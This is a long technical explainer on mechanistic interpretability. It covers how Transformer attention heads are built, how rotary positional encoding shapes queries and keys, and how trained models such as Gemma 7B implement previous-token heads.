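# How Transformers Implement Their Attention Heads

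## What is the difference between knowing what a head does and knowing how it is built?

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and its attention heads carry information from one piece to another. A model the size of GPT-3 has more than nine thousand heads. Researchers have named many heads for what they do. For example, one attends to the previous word, and another finds an earlier copy of a phrase and continues it. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks roughly as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program.

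A name of this kind describes what a head does. It doesn't explain how the network's weights produce that behaviour, which parts of the architecture they depend on, or what a network without those parts would need to implement the same head.

### Inside a head

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each in a table. That vector starts the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and is the only way layers pass information to one another. Each layer has an attention part, whose heads move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Information about other tokens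 can therefore enter a token's vector only through an attention head. *Transformers for software engineers*, a walk-through of the architecture in program code, uses GPT-3's dimensions: 96 layers, 12,288 numbers in each token's residual stream, and heads that each work in only 128 dimensions.

Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector of token $i$. A head has three matrices that turn these vectors into queries, keys and values:

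$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

The dot product $a_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$ is the logit, the raw score of token $j$ from the standpoint of the reading token $i$. (Real implementations divide it by the square root of the head's dimension, which changes nothing in the argument.) The softmax function converts logits into attention weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{a_{i\ell}}}.$$

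The sum stops at $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, and adds the product, $W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$, to the residual stream.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is higher than the other $n-1$ logits by a margin $m$, and those others are all equal, its weight is $1/(1+(n-1)e^{-m})$. A weight of 99% therefore requires a margin of about 6.8 among 10 tokens and about 11.5 among 1,000. The head has to produce that margin through the lengths and directions of its queries and keys.

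Elhage and colleagues point out that the four matrices work in two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the output only through their product $W_Q^T W_K$, which determines where the head reads from. $W_O$ and $W_V$ act only through $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head copies from there and how it writes it. To justify studying the pairs separately, they imagine running the model once to record all the attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the attention-only models they study, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity is in the choice of where to read. Most questions about how a head is built concern that choice.

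### How researchers find out what a head does

The simplest method is to look at a head's attention weights on a passage. They form a triangular grid, with one row for each token that attends and one column for each token it can attend to. A previous-token head shows up as a bright line just below the diagonal. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit Clark and colleagues (2019) with finding heads that link verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake") or pronouns to the people they stand for.

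But a striking attention pattern may have little effect on the model's output. In 2019, as Kadem and Zheng recount, Jain and Wallace replaced learned attention weights with very different ones and got identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often had little effect. So researchers began to intervene on the heads themselves. In ablation, they switch a head off and measure how much worse the model performs. Michel and colleagues ablated each of the 144 heads in BERT, an early Transformer from Google, by setting its output to zero, and found that most mattered little.

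Zero is an arbitrary replacement, though, and later layers may never have received it in training. The head's average output can be used instead, but that can also fail. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of outputs that lie on a circle, whose average is the centre, a value the head never produces. Using the head's output from another real input avoids this problem. No choice of replacement helps with redundancy, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one alone makes that head look useless.

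Patching is more selective. A researcher runs the model on "The capital city of France is" and on "The capital city of Italy is", and stores the internal activations of both runs. If she copies one head's activation from the Italy run into the France run and the probability of "Paris" drops sharply, the answer depended on that head's contribution. If she copies the head's activation from the France run into the Italy run and the probability of "Paris" rises, the contribution was enough to restore the answer, at least in part. Path patching narrows the test to a single connection, such as the one from an early head to a later head that reads its output.

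Such methods have produced a long list of named heads. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, cite nine kinds from earlier papers, among them successor heads, retrieval heads and comparator heads, and add one of their own, the apostrophe head. A few examples:

| Head | What it does | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Attends to the token immediately before | Elhage and colleagues |
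| Diagonal head | Makes each token attend to itself | Barbero and colleagues |
| Induction head | Finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it | Elhage and colleagues |
| Copying head | Raises the probability that a token it attends to will occur again | Elhage and colleagues |
| Apostrophe head | Attends to an apostrophe if one stands immediately before, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text | Barbero and colleagues |

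The names of heads are somewhat idealised. For example, the previous-token head that Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer model also gives some weight to the current token and the token two positions back.

### What a name leaves open

Knowing what a previous-token head does is not enough to write down weights that would produce one. This is true even if the bright line appears in its attention pattern on every text and we know that the induction heads in that two-layer model depend entirely on it to find which token to attend to.

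To do that, one needs queries and keys such that, at every position $i$,

$$q_i \cdot k_{i-1} > q_i \cdot k_j \quad \text{for every other } j \le i,$$

by a margin large enough for the softmax, and whatever the tokens happen to be. The last condition is the hard one. In "I saw the dog chase the cat", the token "the" occurs twice. If the residual stream records only which token stands where, both copies enter the first layer with the same vector, so they get the same key and the same logit. When "cat" looks for the token before it, no choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can favour the nearer "the". The code in *Transformers for software engineers* has just this gap, and the post says so: its attention operation sees all earlier positions and has no means of knowing which are close.

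The network therefore needs a source of position information. It may add a vector for each position to the residual stream at the start. It may use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position. Or it may have only the causal mask, which gives each token a different number of predecessors, and earlier layers would have to turn that difference into a usable signal. All three could produce the same bright line in the attention pattern. We can't determine which one the network uses by looking at the pattern or by ablating the finished head.

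How a head is built also determines which errors it makes. Elhage and colleagues give an example from one-layer models. Suppose a single head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key half makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its output-value half makes "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". Because the output-value half raises both words whichever preposition attends to "keep", the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found such errors when they read the weights. Someone who knew only that the head "completes phrases with *keep*" would have no reason to expect them.

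Researchers can also know how a head is built without knowing what it is for. Barbero and colleagues found a diagonal head in the last layer of Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google. They explain in detail how the head attends to its own token, but not why the model has it. Each token's information already flows forward in its own residual stream, so a head that reads a token and writes back to the same token seems almost redundant. They leave the question open and suggest that the head is perhaps a training "bug".

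### How new is the question?

In their main text, Barbero and colleagues study how Gemma 7B uses RoPE. In an appendix on related work, they contrast their aim with the search for new kinds of head. They want to know how RoPE helps to construct such heads, and they place this work at a "lower level" of interpretability, which studies "how the Transformer implements specific heads". They describe themselves as more interested in "the efficiency of the implementation" than in high-level function alone. Their reason is that knowing what each component contributes gives researchers a better chance of improving it. They believe this is "a rather new type of mechanistic interpretability approach".

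That is partly right. Earlier studies of attention described patterns empirically, but Elhage and colleagues had already aimed for an "end-to-end mechanistic account". They worked from the weights, and in one footnote they raise nearly the same question as the running case: how can a one-layer model learn a head that attends to a relative position? They call the answer straightforward for rotary encoding. For position vectors made of sine waves, they observe that moving along the text amounts to a rotation, so $W_Q^T W_K$ can select any offset by rotating the right coordinates. The outline of a construction was therefore published in December 2021, but the footnote includes no test of whether the trained weights follow it and no calculation of how sharp the resulting attention would be.

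Other researchers started instead with a program and asked what Transformer could run it. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language built around two operations that mirror an attention head. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages values over the marked positions. The RASP compiler infers how many heads and layers are enough to run a given program. For a program that checks whether two kinds of brackets each balance, it infers two layers and three heads in total, the same numbers as in a Transformer that Bhattamishra and colleagues had designed by hand for the task. Accounting for attention in heads and layers therefore also predates the Gemma study.

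RASP stops short at an instructive point. A previous-token head takes one line in it:

`select(indices, indices - 1, ==)`

The equals sign leaves out the hard part of building the head. A real head has a dot product rather than an equality test, so somebody has to find vectors whose dot product peaks when one index is one less than the other. Weiss and colleagues leave this out on purpose, so that a programmer can think about algorithms without getting lost in how they are implemented.

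*Tracr* (2023) compiles RASP programs into actual Transformer weights, though it concedes that compiled models have limits in efficiency and realism. The compiler's output proves that a construction exists, but the compiler's designer chose that construction. The output doesn't show whether training would arrive at anything similar.

Barbero and colleagues' combination of steps seems to be new. They take a component that working language models use, ask what it lets a single head do that the head could not do otherwise, and look for the answer in a trained model with billions of parameters. "Rather new" is a fair description of that programme, but it is too generous for the narrower question of how a head gets its attention pattern.

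### What a head can cost

In this line of research, implementation efficiency means how few resources a head needs to do its job to a stated precision. The resources are heads, layers, dimensions, vector norm and training steps. There is no fixed way to convert one into another, so a claim that one architecture implements a head more efficiently than another is incomplete unless we specify the resource.

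Heads and layers are the easiest resources to count. Barbero and colleagues prove their results for one head "operating in isolation" because they want to capture what they call its "expressive efficiency". They do not claim that several heads in sequence must fail where one does. They cite a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that a Transformer without any positional encoding can recover positions through the causal mask. That proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate practically any function. Barbero and colleagues regard this reliance as a practical limitation, and the network required may be very large. Gemma 7B has a previous-token head in its first layer. An architecture that could form one only in its third layer would need two more layers to do so, and every head that depends on it would also have to come later.

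A network can sometimes do without a dedicated head by composing heads it already has. Elhage and colleagues often see heads that attend one token back but none that attend two tokens back. They guess that two previous-token heads in successive layers already move information two positions, so a dedicated head would add little.

Dimensions are scarce in both attention heads and the residual stream. A head typically has 64 or 128 dimensions, or 256 in Gemma 7B, and any that it uses for position are less useful for matching content. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about a hundred times as many MLP neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Yet heads can waste dimensions, because each head has a full set for copying even when it only needs to convey whether a text is in the first or the third person.

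The norm, or length, of the query and key vectors limits how sharply a head can attend, because a logit can never exceed the product of the two lengths. If a construction points the right key only slightly closer to the query than its rivals, the vectors must be long to produce the margin that softmax requires. Doubling the length of every query and key multiplies every margin by four, so moderate lengths can be enough. In Gemma 7B's diagonal head, Barbero and colleagues find no pair of coordinates with a norm above 10, yet the attention is still firmly concentrated on the diagonal. Very large margins can hinder training, because a saturated softmax passes almost no gradient back to the keys.

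Of a construction's requirements, the number of training steps is the hardest to assess from theory. A construction may need only one head, one layer and modest norms, yet gradient descent may rarely find it. Neither an existence proof nor a compiler can establish whether training will succeed, and a successful training run may be weaker evidence than it seems. Weiss and colleagues trained a small Transformer on a counting task for which they had written a RASP program, and it reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns close to the program's. But they had penalised the network during training for departing from those patterns, so the run shows that a Transformer can represent the solution and that training can reach it with help. Elsewhere they report that ordinary training, without this guidance, occasionally finds the RASP solution too.

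## What does rotary positional encoding give a head to work with?

Without position information, a head processing "I saw the dog chase the cat" can't attend from "cat" more strongly to the nearer "the" than to the other one. Rotary positional encoding (RoPE) makes this possible by rotating each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, before the head takes their dot products. The two copies of "the" are at positions 3 and 6, so their keys end up three steps of rotation apart, and the query for "cat" can match one better than the other.

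RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream and doesn't change the values, so position affects where a head reads but not what it copies from there. RoPE also has no trained parameters. A head therefore has to use its own queries and keys for anything it does with position.

### From a rotation to a sum of waves

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) derived rotary encoding in *RoFormer* from the requirement that the logit may depend on the two tokens' vectors and the distance between them, but not on the pair's position in the text.

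Suppose first that queries and keys have two coordinates, and that we rotate the query at position $i$ by an angle $f(i)$ and the key at position $j$ by $f(j)$. A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. Rotation preserves the lengths and changes the angle by $f(i)-f(j)$. For that difference to depend only on $i-j$, $f$ must grow by the same amount at every position, so we can set $f(i) = i\,g$, where the constant $g$ is the frequency in radians per token.

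Real heads have more coordinates, so RoPE divides the $d$ coordinates into $d/2$ pairs and gives each pair its own frequency:

$$g_k = \text{base}^{-2(k-1)/d}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, d/2.$$

Write $q_i^{(k)}$ and $k_j^{(k)}$ for the $k$-th pair of coordinates in the query and the key (the superscript only numbers the pair), and $\rho(\varphi)$ for the matrix that rotates a pair by the angle $\varphi$. The logit is then

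$$a_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{d/2} \left(\rho(i g_k)\, q_i^{(k)}\right)^T \left(\rho(j g_k)\, k_j^{(k)}\right) = \sum_{k=1}^{d/2} \left(q_i^{(k)}\right)^T \rho\big((j-i)\, g_k\big)\, k_j^{(k)}.$$

The second step holds because transposing a rotation reverses it and the angles of successive rotations add up, so the absolute positions drop out. EleutherAI, a research collective whose 2021 blog post brought RoPE to a wider audience, explains why without matrices. If both tokens shift together by the same number of places, both vectors turn by the same extra angle, and the angle between them doesn't change.

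The same sum is easier to read in terms of lengths and angles, as *TriAttention* (2026) writes it. With $\Delta = i - j$ for the distance and $\varphi_k$ for the angle between the query pair and the key pair before any rotation,

$$a_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{d/2} \|q_i^{(k)}\| \, \|k_j^{(k)}\| \cos(g_k \Delta + \varphi_k).$$

For a given query and key, the logit is a sum of $d/2$ waves that vary with the distance between their positions. RoPE fixes the waves' frequencies. The head's weights and input tokens determine each wave's amplitude and phase.

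### Fast and slow pairs

Each head in Gemma 7B has 256 dimensions, which form 128 pairs. With a base of 10,000, the first pair rotates by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token. Each later pair rotates about 7% more slowly than the one before it, and the last rotates by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token. The table shows three of these pairs for a query and a key that point the same way before rotation. The cosine gives a pair's contribution at each distance as a fraction of its maximum.

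| Pair | Radians per token | Tokens per full turn | Cosine at distance 1 | At 999 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fastest) | 1 | 6.3 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 65 (middle) | 0.01 | 628 | 1.00 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| 128 (slowest) | 0.000107 | about 58,500 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The fastest pair loses almost half of its contribution after one step, so it separates neighbouring tokens very well. But after 999 tokens it has made almost exactly 159 full turns, so its contribution at a distance of 1,000 is nearly the same as at a distance of 1. The slowest pair turns by only 6 degrees over a thousand steps, so it provides almost no information about order at short range.

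*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) measures this trade-off with a "positional contrast", $1 - \cos(g\,r)$, which measures how strongly a pair of frequency $g$ separates a token at distance $r$ from one at distance zero. At a distance of one token, the contrast is 0.46 for the fastest pair and about six billionths for the slowest.

Some pairs rotate so slowly that they never complete a turn in training. In Gemma's standard context of about 8,000 tokens, this is true of the slowest 28 of the 128 pairs. *CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counts 29 such pairs out of 64 in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with a base of 500,000 and a context of 8,192 tokens. On longer texts, these pairs reach angles that did not occur in training.

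### What a norm can tell us

How much can one frequency matter to a logit? The ceiling that the lengths of the query and key put on the whole logit, known as the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, applies to each pair separately as well. Since rotation doesn't change length,

$$\left|\left(q_i^{(k)}\right)^T \rho\big((j-i) g_k\big)\, k_j^{(k)}\right| \le \|q_i^{(k)}\| \, \|k_j^{(k)}\|.$$

This holds at every distance. If either norm is close to zero, the pair can't affect the logit, whatever the angle. Barbero and colleagues rely on this when they study Gemma 7B. They average the norm of each pair over ten Shakespeare quotations and, for each layer, over its 16 heads, then look for the frequencies with large norms. (These are mostly the slow ones.)

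A large norm shows only that a head could use a frequency. A pair with a query norm of 5 and a key norm of 4 can contribute at most 20 to the logit. If it is the fastest pair and the query and key vectors start out aligned, it contributes 20 at distance 0, 10.8 at distance 1 and −8.3 at distance 2. If it is the slowest pair and the vectors start at right angles, it contributes nothing at distance 0 and no more than about 2 in either direction at distance 1,000.

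Even a pair that contributes its maximum to the logits can have no effect on attention. If a slow pair adds 20 to every token's logit, the differences between logits stay the same, and so do the attention weights. A pair with a small norm may also matter if the other pairs' contributions cancel out or are equal for all the candidate tokens. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge something close to this when they note that Gemma's middle frequencies have small but nonzero norms on average and could still play a role.

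Finding out which frequencies a head uses requires examining what each one adds to the logit. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back. The queries and keys in these heads are nearly the same for every token, so each frequency's wave has a nearly constant height and phase. This lets the researchers compare the frequencies' contributions at the distance where the logit peaks.

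### Does RoPE make attention decay with distance?

RoPE works well in practice. EleutherAI trained models of about 125 million parameters that differed in their positional encoding. The one with RoPE reached a validation loss of 2.759, compared with 2.809 for learned position vectors and 2.801 for the learned distance biases of Google's T5 model.

Su and colleagues gave the usual explanation of why RoPE helps. They argue that tokens far apart should have less to do with each other, and with their choice of frequencies, the inner product decays as the distance grows. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) still describes RoPE as "strictly driving the attention magnitude to decay", and blames this for models that gradually stop attending to an image as their answer gets longer.

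What Su and colleagues prove is narrower. Picture an arrow of length 1 for each pair, pointing at the angle $g_k \Delta$, and let $S_n(\Delta)$ be the sum of the first $n$ arrows. Let $h_k$ be the complex number with length $\|q_i^{(k)}\|\|k_j^{(k)}\|$ and angle $\varphi_k$, with one further $h$ after the last pair set to zero. By rearranging the sum they obtain

$$|a_{ij}| \le \Big(\max_k |h_{k+1} - h_k|\Big) \sum_{n=1}^{d/2} |S_n(\Delta)|.$$

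At distance zero, all the arrows point the same way and the second factor is at its maximum. As the distance grows, the arrows fan out and partly cancel, so the factor tends to fall. Su and colleagues illustrate the decay with a plot of this factor, not of logits.

But a falling upper bound doesn't force the quantity it bounds to fall, and the bound's starting height depends on the query and the key. If a head puts all its norm into a single pair, with a product of lengths $H$, the first factor is $H$. The second factor is at least 1, because the first arrow always has length 1. The bound is therefore never tighter than the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, which is also $H$ and doesn't depend on distance, so the proof implies no decay for such a head.

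The logit follows the fanning arrows only if all the $h_k$ are equal, meaning that the query and the key have the same product of lengths, and the same angle between them, in every pair. The standard demonstration makes both vectors all ones, so every angle is zero. Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, covers a slightly more general case in which the query equals the key. Every $\varphi_k$ is then zero, and the logit is a weighted sum of cosines that peaks at distance zero. If the norms are also equal in all of Gemma's 128 pairs, the logit falls to 97% of its peak value at distance 1, 68% at 10, 46% at 100 and 19% at 1,000.

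Whether RoPE favours the nearer token depends on the initial alignment of the query and key. In the earlier example, the two copies of "the" are at distances 1 and 4 from "cat", and we can assume that only the fastest pair matters. If the query and key start out aligned, the copies get 0.54 and −0.65 of the ceiling, so the nearer one scores higher. If they start out opposed, the signs reverse and the farther one scores higher. *LLM Biases* (2026) likewise concludes that, for two identical keys at different distances and without further restrictions, the heights and phases of the waves help determine which position RoPE favours.

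Barbero and colleagues consider aligned, constant vectors an unrealistic oversimplification, and ask what happens without them. Their Proposition 3.2 takes a query and a key whose entries are independent draws from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. With $R^r$ for the full rotation over a relative distance $r$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[q^T R^r k\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every } r.$$

A standard Gaussian vector has no preferred direction, so rotating the key doesn't change its distribution. The rotated key is still independent of the query, and both have mean zero, so their expected dot product is zero.

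An average of zero is weak evidence against decay on its own, since logits that shrank towards zero with distance would also average zero. But the argument supports a stronger conclusion than the proposition. If rotating the key leaves its distribution unchanged, the logit's distribution is unchanged too, including its spread. For 256 dimensions, the logit's standard deviation is 16 (before the usual scaling) whether the tokens are one position apart or a thousand.

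Their synthetic tests support this. The logits fall with distance when the queries and keys are all-ones vectors, but show no such trend when new Gaussian vectors are drawn at every position. They also see no clear evidence of decay when they draw one Gaussian query and one Gaussian key and repeat them along the whole sequence. Constant vectors are therefore not enough to produce decay, and they conclude that the query and key must also be "perfectly aligned".

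These results refute the claim that RoPE itself causes decay, whatever the head does. They don't show how often trained heads have it, because training doesn't produce independent Gaussian queries and keys. The evidence from trained models is mixed. *HoPE* (2024) reports that, under various positional encodings, attention falls off locally but forms a U shape over the whole context. That pattern reflects what the models have learned as well as how they encode position. In *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, Shen, Yin and colleagues treat missing decay beyond the training length as a defect. They suspect that it occurs because too many queries and keys are misaligned, with obtuse angles between them. A head can also learn decay if training favours it, just as it can learn a peak at another distance. Barbero and colleagues show that for any query and any distance,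 some key makes the logit largest at that distance.

One kind of decay survives the reply. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, compare a random key with one that resembles the query, $k^* = q + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small noise with mean zero. If all the entries have standard deviation $\sigma$, the matching key's expected lead at distance $\Delta$ is

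$$\mathbb{E}\left[q^T R^{\Delta} k^*\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q^T R^{\Delta} k\right] = 2\sigma^2 \sum_{k=1}^{d/2} \cos(g_k \Delta).$$

The theorem is consistent with Proposition 3.2. The random key's expected logit stays at zero, while the matching key's starts high, because that key is aligned with the query by construction, and falls as the pairs rotate. With Gemma's frequencies and $\sigma = 1$, the gap between them shrinks from 256 at distance zero to about 117 at 100 tokens and 49 at 1,000. The theorem assumes that a match is spread evenly over all the frequencies, but a head doesn't have to match that way. If it matches only in the slowest pair, more than 99% of that pair's contribution to the gap remains at 1,000 tokens.

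## How does a trained model build a head that attends to the previous token?

A previous-token head's attention should depend only on distance, whereas the attention of a head that does all its matching in the slowest pair barely depends on it. Barbero and colleagues prove that a single RoPE head can attend to the previous token in this way, but that a single head without positional encoding can't. They prove the RoPE case by giving queries and keys that work.

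### One vector and one step of rotation

Pick any non-zero vector $\psi$. Let every query equal $\psi$, and let every key equal $R\psi$, which is $\psi$ with each pair turned by its own frequency $g_k$, as RoPE would turn it over one token. The logit is then

$$a_{ij} = \psi^T R^{\,j-i} R\,\psi = \sum_{k=1}^{d/2} \|\psi^{(k)}\|^2 \cos\big((i-j-1)\,g_k\big).$$

At $j = i-1$, every cosine equals 1, and the logit is $\|\psi\|^2$, the maximum for vectors of this length. RoPE rotates each query one step further than the previous token's key, and the extra step built into the keys cancels this difference.

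No other token can tie with the target. A cosine equals 1 only at whole multiples of $2\pi$. RoPE's frequencies are algebraic numbers, meaning each solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Since $\pi$ is not algebraic, no nonzero whole number of steps adds up to a whole number of turns.

The same construction works for any distance. If every key equals $R^r\psi$, the logit peaks $r$ tokens back. When $r = 0$, the queries and keys are the same vector, which gives a diagonal head. The general version is Proposition 3.1 in the paper.

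But a peak can be very slight, and a previous-token head has to put nearly all its attention in one place. Theorem 5.3 deals with this. Putting the logits above into the softmax gives

$$\alpha_{i,i-1} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j \le i,\; j\neq i-1} \exp\Big(-\sum_k \|\psi^{(k)}\|^2 \big(1-\cos((i-j-1)g_k)\big)\Big)}.$$

Every exponent is negative, so a longer $\psi$ shrinks every term in the sum. For any maximum text length and any tolerance, a long enough $\psi$ brings the weight within that tolerance of 1. The theorem sets no limit on how long $\psi$ may have to be, which depends on how close the second-highest score is to the highest.

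### Why one fast pair is not enough

Suppose that $\psi$ has only one non-zero pair, the fastest, which turns by 1 radian per token. Forty-four radians are seven full turns plus about 0.018 radians, so the token 44 places beyond the target has a cosine of about 0.9998. The target's score is higher by only 0.00016 times $\|\psi\|^2$. Giving the target 99 times that token's attention weight requires a margin of 4.6, so $\psi$ would have to be about 171 long. At 710 places, the angle is almost exactly 113 full turns, and the same margin would require a length of about 50,000. The proof still holds, but no real head could use the construction in this form.

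A second pair removes the competing peak at a distance of 44 tokens. Gemma's second frequency is about 0.931 radians per token, so its cosine at that distance is −0.99, which almost completely cancels the first pair's contribution. The table shows the cosines for Gemma's four fastest pairs.

| Places beyond the target | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
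| 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 2.48 |
| 44 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.92 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 88 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.23 | 2.44 |

With only two pairs, the head would also give a high score at a distance of 88 places, where the rotations of both pairs line up again. The third and fourth pairs prevent this. Such coincidences are more likely in longer texts, so a head benefits from spreading its norm over many fast pairs.

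Slow pairs are a poor substitute because they barely distinguish neighbouring tokens. If a head spreads its norm equally over all 128 of Gemma's pairs, a token next to the target still gets 97% of the target's logit. Using only the four fastest pairs lowers this to 62%, which makes the margin roughly fourteen times larger for the same vector length. Modest norms are then enough to separate the target from its neighbours. With query and key norms of 10 in each of those four pairs, the target's logit is 9.5 higher than its neighbours' after the usual division by 16 for a 256-dimensional head, so the target gets more than 13,000 times the attention weight of either neighbour.

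Cheng and colleagues tested which frequencies trained heads depend on. They took heads that attend at a fixed short distance, left six of a head's 64 pairs unrotated, and measured how much attention remained at that distance. Attention fell most when the six came from the fastest-rotating third of the pairs, mildly when they came from the middle third, and least when they came from the slowest.

Slow pairs can still help a head avoid attending to distant tokens. In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) found this in a head of Phi-1, a small Microsoft model with only 16 rotated pairs per head. The head attends mainly to the current token and the one or two before it. Jonasson averaged its queries and its keys over all positions and plotted what each pair of averages contributes at each distance. One slow pair, which rotates less than half a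 turn over Phi-1's full context of 2,048 tokens, contributes about −35 at distance zero. This contribution hardly changes over the first 50 tokens or so, so it has little effect on how the softmax divides attention among them. At longer distances it is even lower, which reduces the peaks where the faster pairs line up again. Without this reduction, the peaks would make the head attend to some distant tokens at intervals.

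In the theorem, every pair is perfectly aligned at the target, but in Phi-1's head one pair is badly misaligned, which lowers the peak while preserving the margin.

### Where a constant query can come from

The theorem sets all queries equal. A trained head computes each query as $W_Q x_i$, so it has to produce nearly the same query at every position even though the residual-stream vectors $x_i$ differ from token to token.

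Wendler gives the simplest recipe. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream equals 1 for every token, either because a designer put it there or because earlier layers learned to write it. $W_K$ can map this coordinate alone to the key $(1, 0, 1, 0, \dots, 1, 0)$. Setting $W_Q = \alpha R^{-1} W_K$ then makes the query the same vector, rotated back one step and $\alpha$ times as long, where $\alpha$ is a temperature setting, not an attention weight. Wendler built the head by hand with 64 dimensions and ran it on 20 tokens with $\alpha$ at 1, 10 and 100. Before the scores are scaled, the tokens next to the target score about $1.1\alpha$ lower than the target, so $\alpha$ plays the same role as the length of $\psi$ in the theorem. He says real previous-token heads usually look like his version with $\alpha = 100$.

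Both of Wendler's matrices have rank one, so each reads a single direction of the residual stream and discards the rest. He suggests looking for purely positional heads by searching a model for such matrices, but he doesn't report doing so. Based on what Cheng and colleagues found, that search would probably miss those heads.

They studied Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using 500 long texts cut to 6,000 tokens each, they looked for heads that put on average at least 10% of their attention on one fixed distance of fewer than five tokens, and found some in all three models. In each model, either the queries or the keys of these heads have on average more than 90% of their squared length along a single direction. This direction comes from how the weight matrices and the residual-stream vectors combine, and neither is anywhere near rank one on its own.

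The researchers traced the source of the constant in the first layer, but not in deeper layers, where the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier layers. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings, which are the vectors that start the residual stream, lie roughly on a cone, so they all make about the same angle with a common axis. The head's weights pick out the component along that axis, which every token shares, and the differences between tokens contribute little. Qwen2.5 adds a fixed bias vector to every query and key, and the researchers attribute the constant to the very large biases in these heads. One sentence in their paper reverses the size comparison, which contradicts that conclusion and looks like a mistake.

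If content contributes little, these heads should also work on random tokens. In a test on 500 sequences of random tokens, most of the heads kept more than half of their usual attention on their preferred distance, and the attention there was generally at least as high as on real text.

This is good evidence for the main idea of the construction, but it doesn't show that trained models implement the full construction. The 10% threshold includes heads that put most of their attention elsewhere. The theorem also requires both queries and keys to be constant, while the finding guarantees only one of the two. If only the keys are constant, a query can't distinguish tokens by content, but different queries may still peak at different distances. Content can still influence the attention if only the queries are constant, because the keys may differ.

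The vectors also don't have to be perfectly constant. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) replaces the theorem's identical vectors with noisy ones. Each key is a fixed vector plus random noise, and each query is the same fixed vector rotated by $K$ steps, plus its own noise. The average logit still peaks $K$ tokens back because the noise averages out. On a particular text, however, noise in a single key can move the peak to another token if the logits are close.

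Nearly constant queries and keys are very common, according to *TriAttention*. It measures concentration by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors, which gives 1 if all the vectors point the same way. About 90% of the heads in Qwen3-8B score above 0.95, and the scores barely change between mathematics, code and chat.

That can't mean nine heads in ten are positional. For vectors of equal length, a score of 0.95 means they typically lie about 18 degrees from their average direction, which leaves about a tenth of their squared length to vary with content. When the researchers predicted each head's logits from its average query and average key alone, the mean correlation between the predicted and real logits was above 0.5 in three models. So distance explains part of what these heads do, but in many of them it leaves a good deal unexplained. *KVSculpt*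 (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting that consecutive queries have a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 before rotation but together still occupy about 60 of the 128 available dimensions.

### Can gradient descent find the construction?

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a RoPE head attends unevenly even when it receives the same vector at every position, because the rotations differ by position. It also proves that the gradient that would strengthen or weaken this positional preference is not zero. Training can therefore start shaping a positional pattern before the model has learned to tell tokens apart, though the proof does not establish which pattern will result.

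Cheng and colleagues follow the training of a small two-layer, attention-only Transformer with RoPE. They assume that all token embeddings share a fixed component, as on the cone. They also assume that the cosines of the faster pairs add up to roughly a spike at zero and a constant value everywhere else. The second assumption rules out rivals like the one at 88 places. Under both assumptions, they prove that gradient descent produces a first-layer head that attends at a fixed distance, and that the head keeps working on unfamiliar inputs.

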